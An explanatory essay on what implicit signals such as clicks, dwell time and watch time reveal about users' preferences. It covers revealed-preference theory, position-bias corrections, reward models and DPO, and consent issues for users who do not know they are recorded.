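# What implicit behavioural signals from unaware users reveal about their preferences

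## Behavioural signals, ratings and the preferences they stand for

Recommender systems, search engines and AI assistants choose what to show people partly by learning from past behaviour, such as which links people clicked, how long they read, which suggestions they accepted and what they typed next. Economists and philosophers have long asked how well such behaviour reflects what people want. The question now matters in practice because these systems train on that behaviour at large scale.

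Suppose a news app shows a reader six headlines, and she taps the third. She stays on the page for four minutes and gives the article two stars out of five in the rating box at the bottom. When a friend asks her about it the next day, she says she wishes she had not read it.

The tap and the four minutes are *implicit feedback*, behaviour that a system records as a by-product of use and that its operators read as a sign of preference. The four minutes are her *dwell time* on the article. *Engagement* is the clicks, minutes, replies and similar activity that a platform measures. A common measure for writing and coding assistants is the *acceptance rate*, the share of their suggestions that users accept. The two stars are an *explicit rating*, a judgement that a user volunteers or gives on request. A thumbs-up and a choice of the better of two chatbot answers are also explicit ratings.

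All of these are meant to track preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which someone ranks one thing above another. By tapping the headline, the reader shows at most that she ranks it above the other five, or above putting the phone away. This is her *revealed preference*, the one an observer infers from what she chooses or does. Her *stated preference* is the one she reports when asked, in this case to her friend. Her *reflective preference* is what she would endorse after thinking the matter over.

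The philosopher Richard Arneson has a demanding version of this last idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. A person's "ideally considered preferences" are those they would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. It seems hard to work out what these are for any actual person. The reader's remark to her friend is evidence of her reflective preference, but it could mislead. Perhaps the article was celebrity gossip and she was embarrassed. The two stars are also ambiguous, since they could reflect clumsy writing or upsetting news that the writer reported well.

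### Choice as evidence of preference

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure, or utility, that people got from them, though nobody could measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. In the simplest construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. A consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, then rules out her picking Y over X on another occasion when both are available. If her choices from every possible menu satisfy this condition, a single ranking reproduces them all, and an economist can infer that ranking without asking her.

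Inferring a preference from a choice requires knowing the options as well as the choice. If a log records the headline a user tapped but omits the five others she was offered, we can't use it to compare the articles. Even the full list is misleading if she never scrolled down to the last two. A signal's *propensity* is the probability that it is observed at all, for example that a user notices an item or copies an answer she likes. It varies a great deal with the design of the screen.

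The economist Amartya Sen is the best-known critic of the approach. Sen (1973) argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that choice and preference are different things, and he built on the point for decades. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, retells his most famous example. A guest who sees one apple left on the table takes none, because she does not want to look greedy. With more apples on the table, she would have taken one. Her choices break the weak axiom, even though she wanted both an apple and the good opinion of the other guests throughout. An observer who ignores the other options on the table will wrongly conclude that her preferences are contradictory.

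Sen also holds that people sometimes act from "commitment", doing something because they feel they ought to, regardless of its effect on their own welfare. The reader may have opened the article because a colleague wrote it, or because she thinks a citizen should follow the war. Her tap would reflect something she values without showing that she enjoyed the article or gained from it. This is a serious problem for using clicks to measure benefit, because counting more kinds of motive as preferences makes preferences better at explaining choice but worse at tracking welfare. Sen adds that a rational person examines her own preferences and may wish she had different ones, an idea close to reflective preference.

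The theory has survived these criticisms. *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016) describes a modern school that finds Sen's arguments harmless, because leaving motives out of the theory doesn't mean denying that people have them. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) responds to a related charge, that nobody can infer preferences from choices without assuming something about the chooser's beliefs. In Thoma's view, this shows only that the theorist must accept "a limited mentalism". Beck (2024) finds the theory's longevity surprising in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, but grants that it still has considerable power among economists. The dispute may hardly matter for predicting the reader's next tap, because a pattern in her past taps could be enough, but it does matter once somebody treats that pattern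 as a guide to what is good for her.

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five circumstances that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times.

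Their evidence on passive choice comes from retirement saving. At four American companies, between 25% and 43% of new employees had joined the savings plan after six months when they had to sign up for it. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% had joined. In a lecture, Laibson (2010), a co-author of the paper, gives enrolment rates for a typical firm under four arrangements: 40% when employees must sign up, 50% when they need only tick a box, 70% when they have to choose one way or the other, and 90% when enrolment is automatic. He then asks which of the four is the normative preference, a question we cannot answer from the enrolment figures alone.

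Behaviour also becomes better evidence of preferences as people gain experience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time they pay a fee, the chance that they pay it again the next month drops by a third. Few of them can have wanted to pay late fees at first and then changed their minds. By the same reasoning, a person's behaviour in her first weeks with an app is weaker evidence of what she wants than her habits a year later.

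A person's preference about a task can reverse when the time comes to do it. Suppose she gives everything in the future half the weight of the present, and a task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. Beforehand, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her, and she plans to do it. When it is time to do the task, the effort counts in full and the benefit still counts half, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and she drops it. She has revealed two opposite preferences about the same task, and an observer needs some further principle to choose between them.

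Asking someone what she prefers would help, but it wouldn't settle the question. Two-thirds of the employees surveyed at one company said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues therefore don't accept self-reports uncritically, but they think it would be strange to infer someone's real preferences without considering her own view of them.

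### How systems learn from behaviour

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes the basic design that most feeds and recommenders share. The operator collects the posts a user liked or interacted with, trains a model to predict how likely that user is to interact with a new post, and ranks new posts by that prediction. If a reader spends four minutes on an article and then tells a friend she regrets it, similar articles will still tend to move up her screen, because she didn't tell the app.

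Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem, because the designers must infer a mental state from behaviour. A submarine commander using sonar needs physics to turn the return time of an echo into a distance, and the designers would similarly need psychology to get from behaviour to a mental state. More data help them predict clicks, but don't help them infer preferences without some account of how preferences produce clicks.

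Language models take a longer route. A developer first trains a model to continue text and then applies *preference training*, which adjusts it to produce outputs that people prefer. The usual material is a large set of comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, an answer that somebody preferred and an answer that somebody passed over. One common method begins by fitting a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how much people will like an output. It gives each answer a score r and converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

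P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the comparisons. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the language model from changing too much.

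*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023, removes the need for a separate reward model. It replaces r(A) with β · log(π(A) / π₀(A)), where π(A) and π₀(A) are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to answer A, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. This works because, for the model that best balances reward against drift, the reward equals this quantity plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

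Both methods work the same way whether paid raters compared the answers on request or a developer inferred the comparison from a user's behaviour. For example, a developer may count an answer that a user copied as better than one after which she pressed "try again". If that inference is wrong, both methods still train the model on it as if it were correct.

### What an unaware user does not know

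An *unaware user* does not know at least one of three things: that a system records her behaviour, that the behaviour trains a system, or that an AI is involved.

If the reader does not know that the app times her visits, she has no observer to impress, and the four minutes are not distorted by the ways people change their behaviour when watched. This makes her preferences easier to infer, but it also creates the most obvious problem for consent, since nobody can agree to a recording she has never heard of. A privacy policy that she scrolled past may count as legal notice, but it has not informed her.

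Plenty of people could know that their viewing is recorded, because they can see their own history, and still not know that it changes what they and others will see next. This ignorance makes their behaviour better evidence of their preferences for another reason. A *naive user* reacts only to the item on the screen, while a *strategic user* also considers what the system will learn from the reaction, and may skip a video she would enjoy to avoid getting twenty more like it. A reader who does not know about training has no reason to do this, so her tap concerns only the article in front of her. She may have been glad of a history that lets her find an old article again, but that does not mean she agreed to its use in building a product.

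Behaviour can be a less reliable guide to users' preferences when they do not know that an AI is involved. Someone who takes a customer-service chatbot for a human may thank it, soften a complaint, or stay in the conversation out of politeness. Her reactions are genuine, but they are reactions to what she believes is a person, and a developer cannot assume that users who know it is a chatbot will react the same way. Her consent to the conversation is also in doubt, because she might have said less, or never started it, had she known.

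A volunteer in a laboratory study knows that researchers are recording her but may not know that her choices train a model. The word "unaware" therefore means little unless the writer specifies what the person was unaware of.

### Arguments for and against unaware behaviour as evidence

The case for using such behaviour starts with quantity. Every visit to the news app records a tap, several headlines passed over and a dwell time, with no extra effort from the reader and whether or not she leaves a star rating. If she does not know she is being recorded, she is also not performing for the record, as a survey respondent may be. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over talk because behaviour has real consequences and talk usually has none. Reading an article has a small consequence, since it takes up four minutes of the reader's evening. Unreflective behaviour can also be good evidence.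 Kleinberg et al. point out that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in predictable surroundings where people have had practice. For example, someone who has skipped the football pages every day for years probably does not want football.

The same behaviour can have several explanations. A user who spends four minutes on a page may be absorbed, may be rereading a difficult paragraph, or may have put the phone down and forgotten it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed more. The host can't distinguish these cases by watching how fast the bowl empties. In their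 model, which divides the user into an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, even a platform that aims only at its users' welfare can leave them worse off if it mistakes consumption for enjoyment.

The interface also affects the result. The reader might never have seen the article if it had been sixth on the list. If a second article had opened automatically when she finished, the log would have recorded minutes on it that she never decided to spend, much as automatic enrolment makes people savers without their deciding to save.

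Behavioural signals can also reflect impulse. Kleinberg et al. report an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which found that the main feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by White friends for White users in the United States, and the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for each user's interest in the content. When asked directly, people said they valued posts from both groups about equally, but this is weak evidence on its own because people may give socially acceptable answers to questions about race. Two other findings are stronger evidence that impulse plays a role. Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender.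 If impulse is the explanation, the inattention that keeps people from trying to look good as they scroll also let the bias into the data.

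## Clicks and the effect of what was shown

A click can mislead because it was impulsive or, more simply, because people can only click on what they have seen. Before the reader tapped the third headline, the news app had picked six articles out of perhaps thousands, put them in order and displayed as many as fitted on her screen. She scrolled some distance, looked at a few of the headlines and opened one.

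Researchers who study search engines usually reduce these steps to two. Their *examination hypothesis* is that a user clicks on an item if she notices it and, having noticed it, wants it:

P(click) = P(user notices the item) × P(user wants the item once she has noticed it)

A headline's click rate is the share of readers who notice it, called the propensity, multiplied by the share of those readers who want the article. If half of all readers notice a headline and a fifth of those want the article, 10% will click. A headline that everyone notices but only a tenth want to read also gets 10%, so the click rate alone doesn't show which article has more appeal to the readers who notice it.

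*Position bias* is the tendency of higher places in a list to attract more clicks regardless of what is in them. To separate this effect from users' preferences, researchers have to make an assumption about how people notice results. The *position-based model* assumes that an item's chance of being noticed depends only on its place in the list. In the *cascade model*, users read from the top and stop at the first worthwhile result, so the fourth result's chance of being seen depends on how good the first three are. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and found that the cascade model best explained clicks on the early ranks.

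The cascade model does less well on Thumbtack, an online marketplace where people look for plumbers, dog walkers and other professionals. In *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine*, Demsyn-Jones (2022) reports that among customers who contacted exactly two professionals from one list, about 30% contacted the lower one first. A strict cascade model doesn't allow a second contact, or a move back up the list.

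### What people look at before they click

The best-known evidence on what searchers notice comes from eye-tracking experiments at Cornell University. Joachims, Granka and colleagues published them in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005) and, at greater length, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). They gave students ten questions to answer with Google, such as finding a particular homepage or the location of the tallest mountain in New York. In the first phase, they recorded usable eye movements from 29 students. In the second, with 16 students, some saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and others saw the whole page in reverse order.

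The students did not know about the reordering, as the experiment required, and none said afterwards that they had suspected it. But they knew that a machine was tracking their eyes, and they were searching for course credit on questions somebody else had set. This makes them quite different from people who search at home with no idea that anyone keeps a record.

The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first. To check whether the first was simply better, the researchers asked separate judges which results looked more promising. On the normal pages where the judges preferred the first result, students clicked the first alone 19 times and the second alone once. Where the judges preferred the second, students clicked the first alone five times and the second alone twice. When the researchers swapped the two results, the counts favoured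 the top result by 15 to 1 where the judges preferred it and by 10 to 7 where they preferred the one below. The counts are small, but the differences are statistically significant. Joachims and colleagues attribute them to trust in Google's ranking and call the effect *trust bias*, but a habit of taking the first acceptable result would produce much the same counts.

Clicks also depended on the rest of the page. When the results appeared in reverse order, students looked further down, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03, but they still clicked results that the judges rated lower. A click therefore doesn't establish that a result is good in absolute terms, since users might have skipped the same result on a better page.

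Clicks work better as comparisons between results. Suppose a user skips the first two results and clicks the third. She has probably looked at all three, because people mostly read downwards, so we can reasonably infer that she prefers the third to either of the first two. We can't infer anything about the results below it. Joachims and colleagues took this idea from the economic theory of revealed preference. In the first phase, 80.8% of the comparisons they inferred this way agreed with a judge's, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. When judges in the second phase read the pages themselves instead of the short descriptions on Google, the figures were 78.2% and 86.4%.

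Some comparisons are more informative than others. A rule that prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one just below it scored 84.1% in the first phase, but it would have scored 62.4% even if users had blindly clicked the top link every time, because Google's order was usually right. On the reversed pages that rule fell to 70%, while the rule based on skipped results scored 83%. The judges rated how well a result would answer a set question, so their agreement with the clicks is good evidence about relevance to a task, which is narrower than what a person wants to read.

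### Correcting for position

If the examination hypothesis holds and the propensities are known, the correction is to divide each item's click rate by its propensity. Suppose item A, at rank 1, gets 240 clicks per 1,000 displays, and 80% of users notice it. Item B, at rank 4, gets 100 clicks per 1,000 displays, and 20% of users notice it.

A: 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30

B: 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50

A gets more than twice as many clicks as B, but among people who notice them, half want B and fewer than a third want A.

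This method is called *inverse propensity weighting*. In training, each click on A counts as 1/0.80 = 1.25 clicks and each click on B as 1/0.20 = 5. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) traces the method to survey sampling and causal inference. For example, a pollster who is half as likely to reach young people as old people can count each young respondent twice.

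The large weights make the result sensitive to chance. Ten extra clicks on B, which could easily happen by chance, would raise its corrected rate by 0.05, while ten extra clicks on A would add only about 0.01. Engineers often cap the weights for this reason. A wrong propensity estimate can distort the result even more. If 40% of users actually notice B, its corrected rate is 0.25 and A should stay on top.

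Trust bias is a further difficulty. The Cornell students noticed the top two results about equally but still favoured the first, and dividing clicks by the share of people who looked at each result would not remove that advantage. Demsyn-Jones also found that among Thumbtack customers who had scrolled past ten or more professionals, contacts fell faster down the list than the company's own estimate of quality. Engineers therefore tend to estimate a position's whole effect on clicks, which includes trust as well as noticing. Dividing by that effect works if position multiplies every item's clicks by the same factor, but not if trust mainly helps poor results at the top.

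### Estimating propensities and the cost of randomising

The most direct way to estimate propensities is to shuffle the results for some users. Over enough searches, every position then holds items of the same average quality, so any difference in clicks between positions comes from the position itself. But those users get worse results, and *Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (2021) describes even controlled swaps of results as intrusive and harmful to the user experience.

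Thumbtack chose a milder version. In half of its traffic, it picked one of eleven pairs of positions, nearly all adjacent, and swapped the two professionals. To compare positions 8 and 9, for example, the method adds the contact rate at position 8 of the professionals normally shown there to the rate of those moved up from 9, then divides by the corresponding sum at position 9. Both groups appear in the numerator and the denominator, so their quality cancels and the ratio of the two positions' propensities remains. Multiplying these ratios down the list gives each position's propensity relative to the first.

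The share of visitors who contacted anyone was 0.47% lower in the half with swaps, and the share who found a match was 0.46% lower. Neither drop was statistically significant at the usual level, so the true drops could have been close to zero. From the swaps, the company learned that its earlier estimates, made without randomising, had greatly exaggerated position bias because they counted part of the effect of highly ranked professionals' quality as an effect of their position.

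Another reason Demsyn-Jones avoided a full shuffle was that customers might notice the order made no sense, stop trusting it and browse differently. The company would then have measured the position bias of a list it never normally shows. A customer is unlikely to notice that the fourth and fifth plumbers have swapped places, so the measurement is closer to ordinary use, but this also means that people probably took part in an experiment without realising it.

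Companies can sometimes avoid new randomisation. They often test several ranking systems at once, and the same result for the same search may rank second under one and fifth under another. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) introduced *intervention harvesting*, which uses these differences as if they were swaps. Other methods estimate propensity and relevance together from ordinary logs, but they also need some variation. If an article always ranks first and gets clicks 24% of the time, the logs can't show whether 80% of readers notice it and 30% of those want it, or 40% notice it and 60% of those want it. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, prove for one popular family of models that separating the two requires either items that change position or items with overlapping features at different positions. They also find that a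 good existing ranking does no harm if the model describes users perfectly, but can magnify the model's errors if it doesn't.

### Whether the corrections help on real logs

Much of the early support for these methods came from simulations, in which researchers generated clicks from a model of user behaviour and then corrected them with the same kind of model. Tests on real users have had more mixed results.

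Thumbtack's results were encouraging. A ranking system that used the new propensities to correct professionals' past contact rates raised the share of visitors who contacted someone by 1.6% and the share who found a match by 1.7%. A later system trained with inverse propensity weighting added 0.7% and 0.9%, though the statistical evidence for these gains was weaker. Both systems also included other changes, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

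The largest public test uses logs of 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu, recorded in April 2022. Experts separately rated the results of about 7,000 queries from 0 to 4. The first experiments found that four standard corrections were no better overall than training on raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) had reason to doubt this finding, because a random ordering of the rated results beat every model in the original comparison. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, they cleaned the data, re-estimated the position bias and trained new models on about 1.8 million sessions.

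Their methods all showed strong position bias. Correcting for it reliably improved predictions of what users would click, but did not reliably improve rankings by the experts' standard. They scored rankings by *discounted cumulative gain*, which adds up the experts' ratings and gives more weight to results near the top. Of the language models they trained from scratch on the clicks, the best scored 8.48 over the top ten results, without any correction. Correcting the same method with inverse propensity weighting lowered its score to 7.45, while random ordering scores about 6.69. One correction raised a weaker method's score from 7.25 to 7.46. BM25, an old formula that scores how well the words of a query match a document, ranked results better than any of the click-trained models.

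Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. Baidu's existing ranking may already have been so good that little could be learned from the logs. The models were trained on top-ten results, while the experts also rated much less relevant documents, and fewer than 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Finally, the experts may have disagreed with the users. This last explanation matters most for inferring preferences, because a searcher may have had a purpose that an expert could not guess from her query. If so, the better click predictions might reflect a real gain that the experts' ratings did not capture. The data can't show whether this happened, because nobody asked the searchers.

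Correcting for position alone also brought little benefit in a newer test. Yu, Bi and colleagues used about 260,000 queries from Sogou, another Chinese search engine, in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025). On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, raw clicks gave 0.867 and a standard position correction gave 0.866. Methods that also tried to separate an item's position from its relevance did slightly better on most measures, and the best reached 0.868. On the Baidu logs, *RewardRank* (2025) reports 8.42 for a model that learns whether users click anything in a list, against 8.23 for the best uncorrected method and 7.88 for propensity weighting. The last two figures come from Hager and colleagues, so they aren't a second test of the correction.

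Yu and colleagues also compared clicks with relevance labels written by a language model. On a separate set of Baidu queries, the model trained on clicks ranked results slightly better for common queries (0.627 against 0.620), but the model trained on labels did clearly better for rare ones (0.621 against 0.571). They suggest that when most results already match a common query, clicks reflect differences in authority and quality that are hard to see in the text. Rare queries have too few clicks for this to work.

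### Why a missing click is not a dislike

The examination hypothesis also helps interpret missing clicks. Item B goes unclicked 900 times in 1,000. Half of users would want it and 80% fail to notice it, so in 400 of those 900 cases (44%) the user would have wanted B but never saw it. For A, the figure is 60 out of 760, or 8%. Treating a missing click as a rejection would therefore be wrong much more often for B than for A.

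Often nobody knows the propensities. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, faced this problem with four weeks of television records from about 300,000 set-top boxes. A household that did not watch a programme may have disliked it, or may have been out, watching something else or unaware that it was on. But ignoring unwatched programmes would leave only positive examples and badly distort the picture of the household's taste.

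They split each record into a guess about preference and a degree of confidence in the guess. Let r be the number of times a household watched a show, with 0.5 for half an episode. The guessed preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version the confidence is

c = 1 + αr

with α set to 40. An unwatched show has a confidence of 1, a show watched once has 41, and one watched three times has 121. The model learns a list of numbers for each household and each show, and predicts preference from how well the two lists match. In training, it multiplies each squared error by c. A wrong prediction about a show that the household has watched once therefore costs 41 times as much as the same error about an unwatched one, so the model can recommend unwatched shows at little cost.

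Hu and colleagues treated repeated viewing as evidence that a preference exists, without assuming that it measures the preference's strength. Someone may watch her favourite film once but tune in every week to a series she merely likes. They also allowed for televisions left running. If nobody changed the channel, the third programme in a row counted for half as much and the fifth for almost nothing. A few shows had hundreds of viewings, often from recorders, so their tests used a logarithmic version of the formula.

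Hu and colleagues tested the model on the following week's viewing, leaving out shows that the household had already watched. The shows people went on to watch ranked, on average, 8.6% of the way down the model's recommendations. The figure was 10.5% without the confidence weights, 13.4% when the model treated viewing time itself as preference, and 16.5% for a plain popularity list. The model clearly predicted viewing better than these alternatives, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't measure whether it finds shows people would otherwise have missed, which is what a recommender is supposed to do. They collected the data under user agreements and anonymised or aggregated them, but some viewers may not have realised that the box logged every change of channel.

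The formula gives every unwatched show the same low confidence, whether it aired in prime time or at four in the morning. Hu and colleagues suggest varying that confidence with the show's availability, which would bring their method closer to propensity weighting.

### Stated interests, exposure and clicks in a news app

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compares users' clicks with their stated interests, using logs from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. For 698 users with both a profile and recorded clicks, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests 77% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because a few categories are popular with almost everyone. Giving each user somebody else's interests produced a match 62% of the time, and random sets of the same size, drawn according to each category's popularity, matched 55% of the time.

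The match was weaker beyond the favourite category. Park compared each user's stated categories with the three she clicked most, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.23, against 0.14 to 0.16 by chance. Some of the mismatch comes from having few clicks to measure, since the average rose to 0.30 among users with at least five clicks. Stated interests seem to identify a user's main interest fairly well but the rest of her reading poorly.

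The logs came from ordinary use rather than an experiment, so these users had no reason to change their behaviour for a researcher. They had to set their preferences when they joined, so they must have known that the app tailored its news. The logs alone can't show whether they also knew that it recorded their clicks.

Clicks were also much less varied than recommendations. The most common category made up 69% of clicks but only 37% of recommended items. Part of this gap arises because a few clicks can't cover as many categories as a long list of recommendations. When Park cut each user's recommendations to match that user's number of clicks, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

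The recommendation lists were only part of what users could choose from, so the rest may not be due to users choosing narrowly from a varied selection. Of 11,440 clicks that Park could compare with a list from the same day, only 11.3% were on articles in that list, slightly more than the 9.1% expected by chance. The logs do not record whether the user saw the list or whether it came before the click. About 65% of all clicks came through headline sections, and others came through category pages and the home feed. For most clicks, then, the recommendation log does not contain the set of articles the user was choosing from. Without that set, researchers cannot work out which articles the user passed over or correct for where those articles appeared.

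## Reading time, mouse movement and gaze

People click a link before they have seen what is behind it. The reader in the news app tapped her headline based on a few words, and the log would show the same tap whether the article was excellent or empty. Her four minutes on the page came afterwards, so they can reflect the article itself. Dwell time is also plentiful. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) cites a joke-sharing app whose users voted on only about 2 of every 100 jokes they opened, while every opened joke produced a dwell time.

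Readers can stay on a page because it is long, difficult or confusingly laid out, as well as because it interests them. In search logs, dwell time is often the gap between one click and the next click or query, so a person who opens a page and then leaves the computer for half an hour seems to have read it for that long. Some users stay longer or leave sooner to influence later recommendations. Short visits are ambiguous too, because ten seconds may be enough to read a brief news item.

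### Satisfied clicks in web search

Search researchers first dealt with these problems by setting a threshold. The most popular was 30 seconds, and a visit at least that long came to count as a "satisfied click". *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) traces this threshold to Fox and colleagues, who in 2005 compared people's searching with satisfaction ratings they gave through a browser plug-in. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* recounts a similar argument about recommended articles, made in 2014 by Yi and colleagues, then at Yahoo. They argued that click rates miss what people do after the click, and that dwell time depends on context. For example, people spent less time on slideshows.

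Kim and colleagues found clicks that the 30-second rule misclassifies in both directions. Judges thought one searcher was not satisfied after spending 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms, and another was satisfied after spending 19 seconds on a page about what to serve with chicken parmesan.

To see how common such errors were, Kim and colleagues took ten days of logs from a large search engine and asked judges to estimate how satisfied the searcher was with each click. They then built a test set of 3,204 clicks, half satisfied and half not. Dwell time alone was a poor measure, classifying 57% of them correctly when guessing would get 50%. A model using facts about the query and the page, such as topic and reading level, classified 74% correctly without dwell time, and adding the raw number of seconds made no significant difference. Accuracy rose to 81% when the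 model compared the length of each visit with the times typical of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks on similar pages, though some of that gain may come from the additional page features used to estimate those times.

Satisfied clicks became likelier than dissatisfied ones at about 160 seconds on easy pages and at more than 200 on difficult pages. These times are much longer than the 30-second rule would suggest, partly because half the clicks in this analysis were dissatisfied. In ordinary traffic, where the judges found 83% of clicks satisfactory, satisfaction would become the likelier outcome after a much shorter visit. The analysis also relied on a crude label, which counted a click as dissatisfied if the searcher then rephrased her query.

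The two studies of search have opposite weaknesses. Fox and colleagues had searchers rate their own searches through a plug-in, so the searchers knew they were being studied. Kim and colleagues used ordinary searchers, who probably did not know that a stranger would later review their clicks, but the stranger had to guess whether they were satisfied. The guess may be poor for some people, since *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found that searchers differ in how they behave when satisfied. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) also points out that equal increases in dwell time need not mean equal increases in satisfaction, so a system that adds up seconds will give too much weight to very long visits.

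### Watch time and the length of the video

Apps such as TikTok and YouTube Shorts play one full-screen video after another without waiting for a click. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) gives this as the reason their recommenders depend heavily on *watch time*, the dwell time of a video.

Longer videos get more watch time almost automatically. In *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) show this with more than 20 billion views from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Over 11 months, as Kuaishou tried to increase watch time, its recommendations shifted towards longer videos. In *DVR*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that standard models predicted more watch time for long videos than people spent on them, and recommended hardly any short ones.

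The *completion rate*, an obvious remedy that divides watch time by the length of the video, favours short videos because almost anyone will sit through an eight-second clip. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a second problem, termed *noisy watching*, which arises because people need some time to find out that they dislike a video. On Kuaishou, users spent some time watching even the videos on which they pressed a "hate" button, and that time rose with the video's length.

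Their formula treats watch time as a mixture:

w = p · w₊ + (1 − p) · w₋

Here w is the time a user can be expected to spend on a video and p is the probability that it interests her. For videos of that length, w₊ is the average time that interested people watch and w₋ the average time that uninterested people watch. Solving for p gives

p = (w − w₋) / (w₊ − w₋)

Suppose interested people watch an average of 24 seconds of a 30-second video and uninterested people watch 6. For a two-minute video, the averages are 60 and 12. A user watches 15 seconds of the short video and 36 of the long one.

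Short: (15 − 6) / (24 − 6) = 0.5

Long: (36 − 12) / (60 − 12) = 0.5

Her estimated interest in the two videos is the same. She would have seemed to prefer the long one if judged by raw watch time (36 seconds to 15), and the short one if judged by completion rate (50% to 30%).

The log doesn't show which viewers were interested, so Zhao and colleagues estimate average watch times for interested and uninterested viewers by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the data for each video length. They assume the curve with the longer watch times represents the interested viewers. This is a reasonable guess, but it treats as uninterested a viewer who wanted one step of a recipe and got it in eight seconds.

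Other corrections compare each view with views of videos of similar length. Zheng and colleagues take the watch time, subtract the average for videos of that length, and divide by the standard deviation. Zhan and colleagues group videos by length and train a model to predict where a view will rank within its group. It might predict that a user will watch a video for longer than in 70% of the group's views. The model then converts the rank back into seconds, so the prediction for a long video still includes the extra time people tend to spend on long videos. Kuaishou adopted the method and reported more viewing, which was its goal but doesn't show whether people preferred what they watched.

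*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a model for YouTube Shorts. The model first predicts each reaction, such as finishing a video or liking it, from the video's length, the session and the user's general habits. It then estimates preference from what this prediction fails to explain. In a 14-day test, the model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%, but the paper doesn't define the metric, so it is hard to know what improved.

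They also found that the model's score for how much of a video a user would watch, adjusted for the video's length, was about the same for videos that users went on to like and videos they went on to dislike. A different score, which the model had learned from likes, dislikes and surveys, did separate the two groups. Few viewers press either button, and those who dislike a video strongly enough to say so may be unusual. Even so, watch time seems to be a much better measure of how well a video holds attention than of whether the viewer is glad to have watched it.

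### Continuing without interest

In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied people who carry on with things they don't want. They call it *hesitation* when a user needs more time or information to decide whether an item interests her, and *tolerance* when she starts out curious but keeps engaging after realising she isn't interested.

Two surveys on CSDN, a large Chinese community for software developers, received 6,644 and 3,864 responses. Excluding people who didn't say they were aware of recommender systems in daily life left 5,556 and 2,879. Of these, 94% had hesitated over a recommendation. When they spent a considerable time on something and then realised that it didn't interest them, 59% said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt that they had wasted their time. 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept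 happening.

The surveys are good evidence that the experience is familiar, at least to people who work with software, but weaker evidence about its consequences. The questions described a disappointing experience and asked for a yes or a no, which makes it easy to agree, and people often say they will leave a platform and then stay.

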